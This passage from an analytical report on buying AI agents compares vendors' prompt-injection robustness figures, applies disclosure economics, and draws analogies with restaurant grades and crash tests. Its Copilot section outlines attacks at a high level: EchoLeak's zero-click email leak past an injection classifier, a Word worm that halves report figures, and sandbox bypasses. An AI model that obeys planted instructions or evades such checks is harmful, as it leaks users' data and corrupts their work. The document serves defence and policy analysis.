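| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

Sonnet 5 is the weakest of the three on the Gray Swan benchmark and by far the strongest in browsing. Someone who chose Mythos 5 over Sonnet 5 because of the first column would have picked a model that attacks succeeded against about 30 times as often in the last column. A model's robustness depends on the job it is doing, so these tests should not be read as more or less accurate measurements of a single overall quantity.

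Comparing companies is harder still, because the published figures come from different tests. A buyer looking for one figure per developer might find 0% for Anthropic, from Opus 5 in the browser with auto mode. The figure for OpenAI might be 3.77%, the rate at which attacks hidden in outside material succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. For Google, it might be 34%, the share of scenarios in which a swarm of attacking agents beat Gemini 4 Argon in the study by Kurakin and colleagues. Side by side, these figures make Anthropic look best and Google by far the worst.

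The Google test was run with the model's outside defences switched off, so it is best compared with an Anthropic result without safeguards. The coding test provides one, and it also counts scenarios. Opus 5 failed in 13 of 40 scenarios (33%), which is close to Argon's rate.

The budgets still differ, since Shade had 200 attempts per scenario and Google's swarm had 320. At 150 attempts, Argon had failed in only 13% of scenarios, so it might have beaten Opus 5 on an equal budget. The comparison also favours Opus 5 because the swarm developed its attacks against Argon itself, whereas Shade had practised on older models. The attackers' goals differed too, since Google's were harmless, and only one set of tasks involved coding. Nobody has measured how much each difference matters, so the buyer cannot correct for them or tell from these figures which model is more robust.

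The figures for OpenAI's model vary just as much. In the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on the first attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Opus 5's 15-attempt figure was a tenth of that. This comparison at least used the same attacks on both models. Claude ran with Anthropic's safeguards off, while rival models ran as their makers supply them, possibly with filters on, so the conditions did not obviously favour it.

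That comparison has a different weakness, which is that it used a saved list of attacks. Anthropic warns in the same part of the card that fixed lists "can provide a false sense of security". It had just retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models scored at or near the maximum, and scores on the replacement will presumably get there too. The comparison is good evidence that Opus 5 resisted this set of attacks better than its rivals did, but weaker evidence of how the models would compare if someone attacked each one directly.

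### What the developers concede

None of the three developers has shown that its model is immune to prompt injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Anthropic calls preventing such attacks one of its highest priorities and advises against trusting fixed tests. Google DeepMind's researchers conceded something similar when they reported the 34% figure for their own flagship model.

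Such admissions are welcome, but they do little to help a buyer choose. A statement that nobody can fully solve the problem applies equally to every vendor, so making it doesn't put a company at a disadvantage to its rivals. Google's figure is a more damaging admission because it concerns a named product.

The qualifications also tend to get lost when others report the results. The Decoder's headline about the Opus 5 card suggested that Anthropic may have solved browser-based prompt injection, though the article did report the 2.0% from the broader test. A manager who read only the headline would have learned about the zero in 129 scenarios but not the 13 in 40.

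Readers who consult the original system cards have to keep doing so, because new ones come out often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, less than six weeks after the one for Opus 5, and the card for version 5.2 followed by mid-November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he has read so many of these cards that he now concentrates on what is new. Prompt injection is one of 37 headings in his review. Few companies buying an agent can spare someone to read the cards as closely as he does.

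### Whether publication improved the product

Publishing the same kind of test at each release could put pressure on a vendor, since customers and journalists would notice if the results got worse. Anthropic's computer use results improved during 2026. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, the number in a later test. In that test, with safeguards and extended thinking on, Opus 4.8 also failed in 8 scenarios and Opus 5 in one.

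The fall from eight to one is large, but some of it may be specific to the test. A company that sees the same scenarios at every release can get better at those scenarios without getting better at others. Anthropic states that the 129 browser environments never appeared in training, but does not say the same in its accounts of the coding and computer use tests. The improvement in the browser test is therefore more convincing. With safeguards off and extended thinking on, the number of failed scenarios fell from 81 for Opus 4.8 to 11 for Opus 5.

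It is much harder to say that disclosure caused any of this. Anthropic had other reasons to fix the problem, including customers who wanted to leave its agents unattended. Comparing its progress with that of vendors that publish nothing would help test this, but outsiders have no results from those vendors to track over time.

### Why sellers might reveal everything

Economists have a well-known argument, which they call unravelling, that sellers will disclose quality even if no law requires it, starting with those whose products are best and continuing down the market.

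Suppose five vendors sell agents worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to a buyer. Each vendor knows the value of its own agent and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the five values but not which agent has which. If all five vendors stay silent, buyers offer the average, 60, for each agent.

The vendors with agents worth 100 and 80 can get more by proving their agents' worth, so they publish. Buyers now know that a silent vendor's agent is worth 60, 40 or 20, and their offer falls to 40. The vendor whose agent is worth 60 then gains by publishing, and the offer for the remaining two agents falls to 30. The vendor at 40 publishes next. Only the vendor at 20 stays silent, so buyers can infer that its agent is worth 20. The information asymmetry disappears because vendors can prove their agents' quality, which good sellers could not do in Akerlof's market, causing it to collapse.

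The result depends on strong conditions. Sellers must have the information, buyers must know that they have it, and publishing must be cheap. The information must also be verifiable, and buyers must assume the worst about sellers who withhold it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) note in *When Life Gives You AI* that real markets often unravel only partially, because sellers publish selectively, obscure bad news or make their products hard to compare. For example, healthier foods tend to carry voluntary labels, while many unhealthy ones do not.

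### Why unravelling stops early for agents

The verification condition fails first. Vendors choose the test, and a weak agent can get a perfect score on an easy one, as an undefended GPT-5 Mini did against static attacks. A published figure is therefore weak evidence of robustness, so vendors lose little by not publishing one.

The second difficulty comes from Grigg's point that sellers may not know how good their products are. Suppose there are ten vendors, two at each of the five values above, and only one of each pair has run a proper test. The five untested vendors have nothing to publish. Their agents are worth 60 on average, or 300 in total. If the tested vendors at 40 and 20 keep quiet as well, the seven silent agents are worth 360 in total, and buyers offer

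360 / 7 ≈ 51.

At that price of 51, the tested vendors at 60, 80 and 100 gain by publishing, but those at 40 and 20 do better by staying silent, so unravelling stops. The vendor that knows its agent is worth 20 gets 51 for it, and can plausibly tell buyers that it has no results to publish. The more vendors skip testing, the more easily those with bad results can pass as untested. Vendors may even prefer not to test, so that they have no bad results to conceal.

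Vendors are also discouraged from disclosing results because a strong adaptive test takes skilled people or a lot of computing, and its result, like Google's 34%, is likely to look worse than a rival's result on a weaker test.

Buyers do not seem to assume the worst about vendors that stay silent on safety. Staufer and colleagues chose their 30 agents partly for popularity and commercial importance, and vendors disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them, so those products had become prominent without such disclosure. Buyers may have valued them a little less for it, but not enough to change the vendors' behaviour. A buyer who refused to deal with silent vendors would have had only five of the 30 agents to choose from.

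The pattern in the index resembles a market in which unravelling began and then stopped. Staufer and colleagues found the fullest safety reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. This only weakly supports the idea that the most robust sellers disclose first. These companies also have more money for testing and attract more attention from governments, so they might publish more even if their agents were no more robust than the rest.

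### A simulated market of good and bad AI systems

Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment on how buyers respond to disclosure. Over ten rounds, participants worked through three kinds of task, one of which was judging whether a hotel review was fake. In every round, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons".

Each system had one score for accuracy and another for the quality of its training data. The second score represented how well the system's accuracy would carry over to new cases, so a system could have a good accuracy score and still be a lemon.

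The researchers varied the share of lemons (low, medium or high) and what participants could see. Participants given no disclosure saw neither score, while those given partial disclosure saw every system's accuracy. This gave six groups, with each participant in only one. A seventh group faced a high share of lemons but saw both scores, to show what people would do with full information.

Without disclosure, participants noticed roughly how risky the market was but adjusted too little. They used the AI systems too little when lemons were rare and too often when lemons were common, even though the overuse lowered their results. They learned only a little over the ten rounds.

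With partial disclosure, participants used the accuracy scores to avoid many of the lemons, and the benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in their number. The benefit was smaller when lemons dominated the market, because people became worse at using the scores. Disclosure did not change how often participants delegated, but they chose better systems when they did.

Under full disclosure, participants saw both scores and avoided the lemons, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They lost about 20% compared with delegating everything. On average, they did no better than people who saw only the accuracy scores in a market with few lemons. Erlei and colleagues suggest that caution about risk may explain the reluctance to delegate, and conclude that short, enforceable disclosures may work better than complete but complicated ones.

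The result is encouraging for anyone who wants vendors to publish a few clear figures instead of 190 pages, but it only supports a common measure that all vendors have to report. In the experiment, every system displayed a true score on the same measure, so no seller could leave out a bad number or choose a more flattering test. Agent vendors can currently do both, because they choose which figures to publish, if any.

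The simulated buyers also had an easier task than real buyers, because they learned a system's quality by using it. Resistance to prompt injection is a credence good, meaning that buyers find it hard to judge even after use. This makes reliable disclosure more valuable to them, but it also makes a misleading figure harder to catch.

The participants were all buyers, and their choices did not change the ten systems, so the experiment cannot show how vendors would react to a compulsory score. If the score came from a fixed list of attacks, vendors could prepare for that list. Buchsbaum and colleagues proved that any finite test known to the seller has this weakness.

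## Public grades: restaurant hygiene and car crash tests

Two real markets have something close to the common measure in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues. Restaurants in Los Angeles County post hygiene grades in their windows, and two American organisations crash-test new cars and publish ratings. Both are standard examples of disclosure that worked, although the best-known finding about the restaurants has not held up well. In both markets, people also learned to aim for the grade itself.

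### Grade cards in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display the result of their latest hygiene inspection, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors start from 100 and deduct points for each violation. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that score below 70 get a card showing their numeric score.

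The county had inspected restaurants for years, but customers saw little of the results. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) uses the introduction of grade cards to study what happens when customers can see them. It combines every inspection from 1996 to 1998 with restaurants' tax records and with hospital admissions across California. Each city in the county decided whether to make display compulsory. In cities that did not, inspectors still issued a card and the restaurant chose whether to show it, so the study could also compare compulsory and voluntary display.

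Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points (5.3%) under compulsory display and by 3.25 points (3.9%) under voluntary display, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Customers also responded to the grades. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no measurable effect on its revenue. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. The average restaurant in the sample had annual revenue of about $260,000, so an A brought in roughly $13,000 a year more than a B.

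The cities where posting grade cards was voluntary offer a test of unravelling, the theory that sellers will disclose their quality without being forced. Hygiene scores rose almost as much there as in the mandatory cities, but Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants may have expected posting to become mandatory. The revenue figures give the theory less support, since an A did not raise revenue significantly more than a B or C in the voluntary cities. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers took a missing card to mean that the restaurant had not been inspected yet. If so, a restaurant with a B could withhold its card and be taken for an uninspected one, much as an agent vendor can withhold a bad result and be taken for one that never ran a test.

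### The dispute over hospital admissions

Higher scores might only have reflected more lenient inspectors. In the programme's first year, the county's public health director could offer no evidence of safer food except the higher grades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inspection Grades Up for Eateries in County*. Jin and Leslie's most influential finding was therefore their estimate that compulsory grade cards cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

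Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report that officials or commentators cited Jin and Leslie's finding in 61% of the grading debates they identified. They reproduced the 20% result, then extended the hospital data back to 1983 and collected salmonella reports back to 1964. The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state just before Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995.

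Salmonella rates were already falling across Southern California when the first grade cards went up. In 1998 the reported rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original statistical model to the other Southern California counties, they found the same "effect" of grading, although none of those counties had changed its policy.

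The model also had a flaw that exaggerated the effect. It compared admissions for food-borne illness with admissions for other digestive disorders, in Los Angeles and elsewhere, but used a single trend for both kinds of illness in the comparison area. Ho and colleagues' figures show the effect of this flaw when the comparison area is the rest of Southern California. After 1998, food-borne admissions were about 17% lower in both areas, and other digestive admissions were 8% to 9% higher in both, so grading appears to have made no difference. The single trend averaged the fall and the rise in the comparison area into a drop of about 5%, which made the fall in Los Angeles look unusually steep. As a result, the estimated effect of grading was a 24% reduction. With separate trends, the estimate becomes a 2% increase.

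Jin and Leslie (2019), replying in a paper with the same title, still found a pronounced decline in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but not compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the decline had begun in 1994. The main source of the outbreak appeared to be a single egg ranch, and egg producers had since tightened their practices. They also quoted Jin and Leslie accepting that estimates with separate trends are "more trustworthy".

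The outbreak is the better explanation, because the comparison still favours grading in northern California, which the outbreak spared. But Ho and colleagues have not shown that grading did nothing for health. Their estimate for compulsory grading, using data up to 2009, has a 95% interval from a 14% fall in admissions to a 23% rise. They could easily have missed a real reduction of 10%, since Los Angeles had only 300 to 450 such admissions a year in the late 1990s. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand.

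### Inspectors and the A grade

The grade cards changed how inspectors behaved, even though restaurants do not choose their inspectors. Jin and Leslie found that scores were spread smoothly before 1998 but afterward clustered at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Some restaurants may have done just enough to get an A, but Jin and Leslie thought it more plausible that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short.

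Makofske (2017), in *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*, tested whether inspectors deduct fewer points when doing so would raise a restaurant's grade. Most violations carry a fixed deduction, but for eleven the inspector deducts either 2 or 4 points, depending on severity. A restaurant that has lost 8 points elsewhere gets an A if the inspector deducts 2 and a B if the inspector deducts 4. Makofske examined 140,163 inspections from 2014 to 2016. Inspectors were 28% to 40% more likely to choose the smaller deduction when it would secure a higher grade, even compared with inspections of slightly cleaner restaurants whose grade was not at stake.

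He estimated that inspectors had manipulated as many as 5,921 scores, which is 4% of the total but 27% of the inspections in which the choice could change the grade. Restaurants aiming for exactly 90 would not explain this well, because the pattern held for all eleven violations, and two thirds of the restaurants that earned an A in such an inspection did so only once in the two years.

The county then tried to make an A harder to get. The Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Changes to the Retail Food Facility Grading System* (2016) announced that two major violations in one inspection would cost an extra 3 points. Under the old rule, a restaurant with two 4-point violations and nothing else scored 92 and kept its A. Under the new rule, it scores 89 and gets a B, but if the inspector records one of the violations as minor, it scores 94 and keeps its A. Makofske (2025), in *Making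 the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, estimates that inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction where the new rule had put a grade at stake. The inspectors most prone to this seem to be stricter than their colleagues in general, so replacing them might make inspections more lenient overall.

Customers learn little from grades if almost every restaurant has an A. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) found that this had happened in San Diego and that a good score in New York did not meaningfully predict later cleanliness. In Los Angeles, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when grading began to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. That rise probably reflects both cleaner kitchens and more lenient grading.

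Makofske blames the letter grades, because one more point raises the grade at 89 but not at 93. Showing the numerical score on the card would weaken the temptation to inflate it. A public grade for AI agents would have the same problem if, say, every agent with an attack success rate below 1% received an A. Testers often have to judge whether a partly successful attack counts, and near the cut-off that judgement could be worth a lot of money to a vendor.

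### Who crashes the cars

The federal government's New Car Assessment Program crashes the full width of a car's front into a wall and awards up to five stars, which appear on a new car's window sticker. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) runs its own tests and rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. The insurance industry funds the institute, as AutoInformed's *IIHS Slams Luxury Cars over Frontal Crash Protection Results* notes. Insurers pay when people get hurt, which gives them a reason carmakers lack to want accurate ratings. In the institute's older frontal test, which began in 1995, 40% of the car's front strikes the barrier.

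Researchers can compare crash ratings with deaths because the authorities record fatal crashes. IIHS researchers have found that drivers of cars rated good in the 40% test were much less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The institute was assessing its own test, and the cars rated good may have been safer in other ways. Still, nobody can yet make this check for AI agents, because successful attacks can go unnoticed.

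### The small overlap test

By 2012 carmakers had learned to do well in both frontal tests, and most designed their vehicles "to ace" them, said Adrian Lund, then the institute's president, according to Automotive Fleet. But neither test covered crashes in which only the front corner of a car hits a tree, a pole or another vehicle, so that the impact misses the parts built to absorb it. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that these small overlap crashes made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously injured or killed people in the front seats.

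The institute therefore added a test in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, strikes a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. It began with 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars, because such models tend to get new safety features first. Only the Acura TL and Volvo S60 earned a good rating. One car was rated acceptable, four marginal, and four poor, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4. Buyers could have learned very little about this kind of crash from high scores on the old tests.

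Carmakers responded quickly by strengthening the passenger compartment, extending bumpers and lengthening the side airbags, and two thirds of 2017 models earned a good rating, according to IIHS (2017). This is stronger evidence of improvement than the restaurant scores, because engineers can measure the new structures and an inspector's sympathy can't affect how far a car crumples.

Some of the improvement was limited to the driver's side. For *Small overlap gap* (2016), IIHS engineers ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. The Day's *IIHS considers adding front passenger protection ratings* (2016) reports that three of the others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

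Buyers could not have found this out by looking. The Toyota RAV4 had a visible extra piece of structure on one side, but the Subaru Forester looked the same on both sides and still crumpled more on the passenger's. In Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*, the institute suggests that Subaru probably used a different material, or metal a few millimetres thicker, on the driver's side.

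The cars protected drivers on the road as well as in the laboratory, so this was not cheating of Volkswagen's kind. The institute sensibly started with the driver's side, because every car has a driver and many have no passenger. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and someone who bought a car for its good rating would reasonably have assumed that the rating covered both seats. The institute has since added a passenger-side rating. It might have avoided the problem by choosing the side at random on the day of each test, in line with Buchsbaum and colleagues' advice to hide the test from the seller.

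Leslie had also warned that American health insurers might change their conduct to earn the best grade, even if its criteria were not ideal for them (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). A vendor whose agent was publicly tested against email attacks could similarly harden its handling of email but neglect calendar invitations.

### Would a public grade work for AI agents?

Four conditions helped these grades to inform buyers.

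| Condition | Restaurants | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is stable | Bacteria do not study the inspection rules | Trees and poles do not aim for a car's weak side |
| The seller does not choose the tester | County inspectors arrive unannounced | A federal agency and insurers run the tests |
| Buyers see the result when they choose | Card in the window | Stars on the window sticker |
| Retesting is cheap for the number of sales it covers | Two or three short visits a year | One result covers every copy of a model until a redesign |

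Prompt injection fails the first condition badly. An agent's score can fall when a better attacker comes along, as Gemini 4 Argon's did, whereas a car that did well in the 2012 test would do equally well in the same crash today. Each grade would therefore need an expiry date and the name of the attacker used in the test. Attackers can also read public grades and target the agents with the worst ones. That would hurt the customers of weak agents at first, but would also give vendors a strong reason to improve.

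An independent tester is easier to arrange, because government institutes already help run attacks on leading models. The Los Angeles restaurant grades show that independence from the seller is not enough, so the tester should also define a successful attack before testing starts and use software to apply that definition wherever possible.

Showing the result to buyers would be easier still. Los Angeles restaurants had inspection scores before 1998, but customers began to act on the scores only when they appeared in restaurant windows. Agent vendors could put a grade on the sign-up page instead of deep inside a system card. Deciding what the grade covers is harder. A car's structure is fixed when it is sold, but a deployer may connect an agent to a dozen tools that the tester never saw. Grades for a few typical setups, such as coding, browsing and office work, would serve buyers better than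 a single grade.

The cost of retesting is the hardest practical problem. Los Angeles County made about 75,000 inspections in 2003, but each was short, and in 1998 a restaurant that wanted an extra one paid $161. Vendors of agents can change the underlying model every month or two. Rerunning a fixed list of attacks after each change is cheap. A new adaptive attack is far more informative, but it is expensive. Google DeepMind's adaptive attack allowed up to 32,000 queries for each model, not counting the attackers' own computing. A public laboratory could probably afford that for the ten most popular agents, but not for every agent on sale, and contests between skilled people would be harder to repeat that often.

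Structural controls come much closer to meeting the conditions, because an engineer can check them without a skilled attacker's help and repeat the check after every update. A public grade could cover these controls much as crash ratings cover a car's structure. Buyers would learn more about the model's own resistance from a dated figure than from a letter grade.

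## The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaws: what vulnerability reports tell buyers

No public body grades the security of AI agents, so buyers often learn of a weakness only when an outside researcher finds it, reports it privately to the vendor and publishes an account some months later. Many serious flaws receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Researchers have reported a series of prompt injection flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. These reports contain facts that buyers could not have discovered themselves, but the number of reports is a poor measure of the product's security.

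### EchoLeak

Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, spent about three months examining Copilot before it found the flaw it named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. A stranger could send an employee an email that made Copilot leak confidential material from the employee's messages and files. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain that the attack got past a classifier that looks for injected instructions and exploited a gap in a structural control that limited the websites Copilot's interface could contact.

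Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found related problems in May and then fixed those too, on its own servers. Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's technology chief, told Goldman that five months was very long for a flaw of this kind, and that it took so long partly because Aim had to explain a new type of problem to the right teams at Microsoft.

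Microsoft rated the flaw critical, scoring it 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. It told customers that it had dealt with the problem before it affected any of them and that they did not need to do anything. But Microsoft had known about the flaw for about four months while its customers did not, which is the kind of private information Akerlof's model describes. Microsoft had a good reason for silence, since an early warning would also have helped attackers. Customers also had little way to check that nobody had used the flaw, because the attack made Copilot hide where its instructions had come from.

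### Two fixes for Copilot in Word

A Norwegian data scientist reported a flaw in Word that Microsoft has found harder to fix. In *Context Collapse, Part 3*, Måløy (2026) describes how Copilot may follow instructions hidden in a document when an employee uses that document as source material. Copilot can then alter the new document and copy the instructions into it, so that a colleague who reuses it passes them on. In his demonstration, Copilot halved the figures in a financial report, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. The instructions spread only when someone drafts or edits a document with Copilot.

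| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the flaw |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms it |
| 3 April | First fix |
| 9 April | The original wording fails, but a new version of the attack works |
| 14 July | Second fix, an upgrade to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | The attack works on the newer GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Måløy publishes, 144 days after his report |

Måløy had originally given Microsoft 90 days. When he published, nobody had a robust fix for the whole class of attack, so he described how it worked but withheld the wording. After the first fix, Microsoft could truthfully have said it had stopped the attack he reported. So when a vendor says it has fixed a prompt injection flaw, buyers should ask whether anyone has since tried a different wording.

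According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, Microsoft responded that it blocks malicious instructions at several points and that customers should treat unfamiliar content with caution and review what Copilot produces. The advice is sound, but checking every figure removes much of the reason to pay for Copilot. These customers could at least change how they worked, whereas EchoLeak's potential victims heard about the flaw only after it was fixed.

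On 3 December 2026 the security company Cato Networks described three more zero-click flaws in Copilot, in a post called *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Microsoft had fixed them on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). In one respect these flaws are more worrying than a model that follows bad instructions, because Microsoft's documentation described a sandbox that blocked outgoing traffic, and the block failed. Structural controls like this one still need to be checked, though they are easier to check than a model's judgement.

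### Why the number of reports misleads

Vendors can fix hosted services without telling anyone. Since 2024 Microsoft has published CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install, and Google Cloud adopted a similar policy later that year. Less serious flaws may never become public unless the researcher writes about them. Customers who aren't told about a flaw can also remain exposed, because some fixes require them to act. iTnews reports that Microsoft fixed a flaw Måløy had found earlier in Copilot's memory for every customer. The fix for another of his earlier finds, in Outlook, works only if the customer has turned on a setting that marks external senders.

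A vendor can also decide that a report does not describe a vulnerability. The blog HackingPassion says Microsoft closed four of the researcher John Russell's reports about Copilot for this reason, although Anthropic's Claude refused the same attacks. Microsoft was at least partly following its published severity classification. One report concerned a leak of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the classification says that extracting those instructions is not a vulnerability. Anthropic's reply that auto mode was working as designed had a similar effect, since behaviour a vendor regards as intended is unlikely to appear in a list of its flaws.

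The same classification rates prompt injection as critical if it steals another user's data or takes privileged actions without a click, and as important if the victim has to click. An attack that only manipulates the model's output gets no severity rating. This group could include an attack that makes the email assistant leave an urgent deadline out of its summary and, on a plain reading, one that halves the figures in a report. Microsoft did open cases for Måløy's findings and work on them, so an unrated attack can still get attention. But a buyer who searches only for critical flaws may miss attacks that corrupt the agent's work without stealing anything.

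Another problem with counting CVE numbers is that one weakness can produce many reports and one number can cover several attacks. Måløy's Outlook report described three ways to manipulate Copilot, and Microsoft gave them a single number, CVE-2026-55145. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes several problems in the business and consumer versions of Copilot that share CVE-2026-24299. In August 2026 other researchers published a chain of flaws under CVE-2026-24301, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. The four numbers since EchoLeak's discovery are closer to one design weakness that researchers keep rediscovering than to four separate mistakes, since all language models read instructions and data through the same channel.

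Press coverage can add to the confusion. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but Cato's researchers developed the attacks and knew of no criminal use.

Simply counting published flaws makes the vendors that welcome reports look worst. Suppose two agents have 20 flaws each. One vendor pays researchers, receives 12 reports, fixes all 12 flaws and publishes them. The other discourages testing, and fixes and publishes only two. The first vendor appears six times as bad, although its agent has eight flaws left and its rival's has 18. Popularity also distorts the count, because researchers get more attention for breaking a product with over 30 million paid users than one with a few thousand. If buyers penalize vendors for published flaws, vendors have a reason to discourage researchers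 from looking for them.

### What earns a bounty

A bug bounty is a payment to outsiders who report flaws. Large AI companies mostly pay for reports that show a prompt injection causing harm, not for reports that only show a model will follow planted text.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer product, excludes prompt injection that affects only the attacker. For a critical attack on another user, it offers up to $8,000 under the category that includes prompt injection, or $12,000 if the flaw counts as information disclosure. Code injection, an older kind of flaw, can earn $30,000. For the business product, which has access to companies' files, Microsoft ran a dedicated bounty from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a hacking event. At other times, reports about this product may qualify under broader programmes. Under both sets of rules,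 Microsoft may decline to pay for types of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". A strict reading could exclude most prompt injection, since Microsoft is working on general defences against it.

Google (2023) first published reward criteria for flaws in its AI products in October 2023, and it opened a dedicated programme two years later. Google treats a prompt injection alone as a content problem, but it treats a resulting harm, such as an unlocked door, as a security flaw. This is why SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injection is out of scope, while OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists injections that qualify, such as one that makes Google Home unlock a door. According to SecurityWeek, the top reward is $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in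 a leading product, and $15,000 for attacks that steal sensitive data.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems. It covers outside text that hijacks a user's agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to confirm, but it excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which a criminal could repeat until it worked.

Anthropic has run bounties on new models before release, but a researcher who finds a hole in a finished product may get nothing. Willison describes how Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer to a website. Anthropic closed the hole but declined to pay, saying it had already found the problem internally. That may well be true, and most bounties exclude known flaws, but Paul had to take Anthropic's word for it. If researchers expect such an answer half the time, a $12,000 bounty is worth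 only $6,000 to them when they decide whether to start work.

### The price of a working attack

Bounties could also give buyers evidence of how secure a system is. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), Stuart Schechter proposed measuring security by the cost of finding a new way to break a system, and using a market to reveal that cost. The vendor offers a reward for a successful attack and raises it until someone claims it. While the reward is unclaimed, buyers have evidence that finding an attack costs more than the amount offered. Once someone claims it, that amount is an upper limit on the cost.

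Suppose two vendors each offer $10,000 for a successful attack on their agent and raise the reward by $10,000 a month. Someone claims the first vendor's reward at $30,000, while the second vendor's goes unclaimed until it reaches $120,000. A criminal who expects to make $50,000 from stolen records has a reason to attack the first agent but not the second. Buyers can compare the two amounts without knowing anything about prompt injection. The method also partly answers Grigg's doubt about the hired burglar, because anyone may try and the vendor pays only if an attack succeeds.

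Vendors currently set bounty amounts in advance and judge the claims themselves, so buyers cannot tell from Google's $15,000 for data theft and Microsoft's $12,000 which company's agent is harder to attack. The amounts may also be far below the cost of the work. If Aim had assigned three researchers to Copilot for three months at $15,000 a month each, finding EchoLeak would have cost it $135,000. Aim could still profit from the publicity, because it sells AI security. When nobody claims a low bounty, the reason may only be that capable people have better uses for their time.

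When a vendor fixes an ordinary software flaw of the kind Schechter considered, the attacker normally has to find a different one, at a similar or higher cost. A fix for prompt injection may not set the attacker back as much. Måløy had a working attack within six days of Microsoft's first fix and within one day of its second. Later attacks may therefore be cheap even if the first was expensive, so buyers would learn more from the price of a successful attack after a fix than from the price of the first one. Any such price would need a date, as a public grade would.

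### Six thousand failed attempts

An open challenge applies the same idea more simply. In 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant and try to make it leak a secret. According to Willison, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email. Willison took the result as a sign that developers' training had made such attacks much harder, but he still would not rely on it where an attack could do irreversible damage.

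The 6,000 failed attempts were neither independent nor equally good. If they had been both, they would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. Contestants averaged three attempts each, compared with almost 600 in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Even in that competition, nobody beat the older Opus 4.5 in most scenarios, and the challenge's single scenario, one assistant guarding one secret, might resemble any of those. The challenge also counted only leaks, so an assistant that ignored every email would have done just as well.

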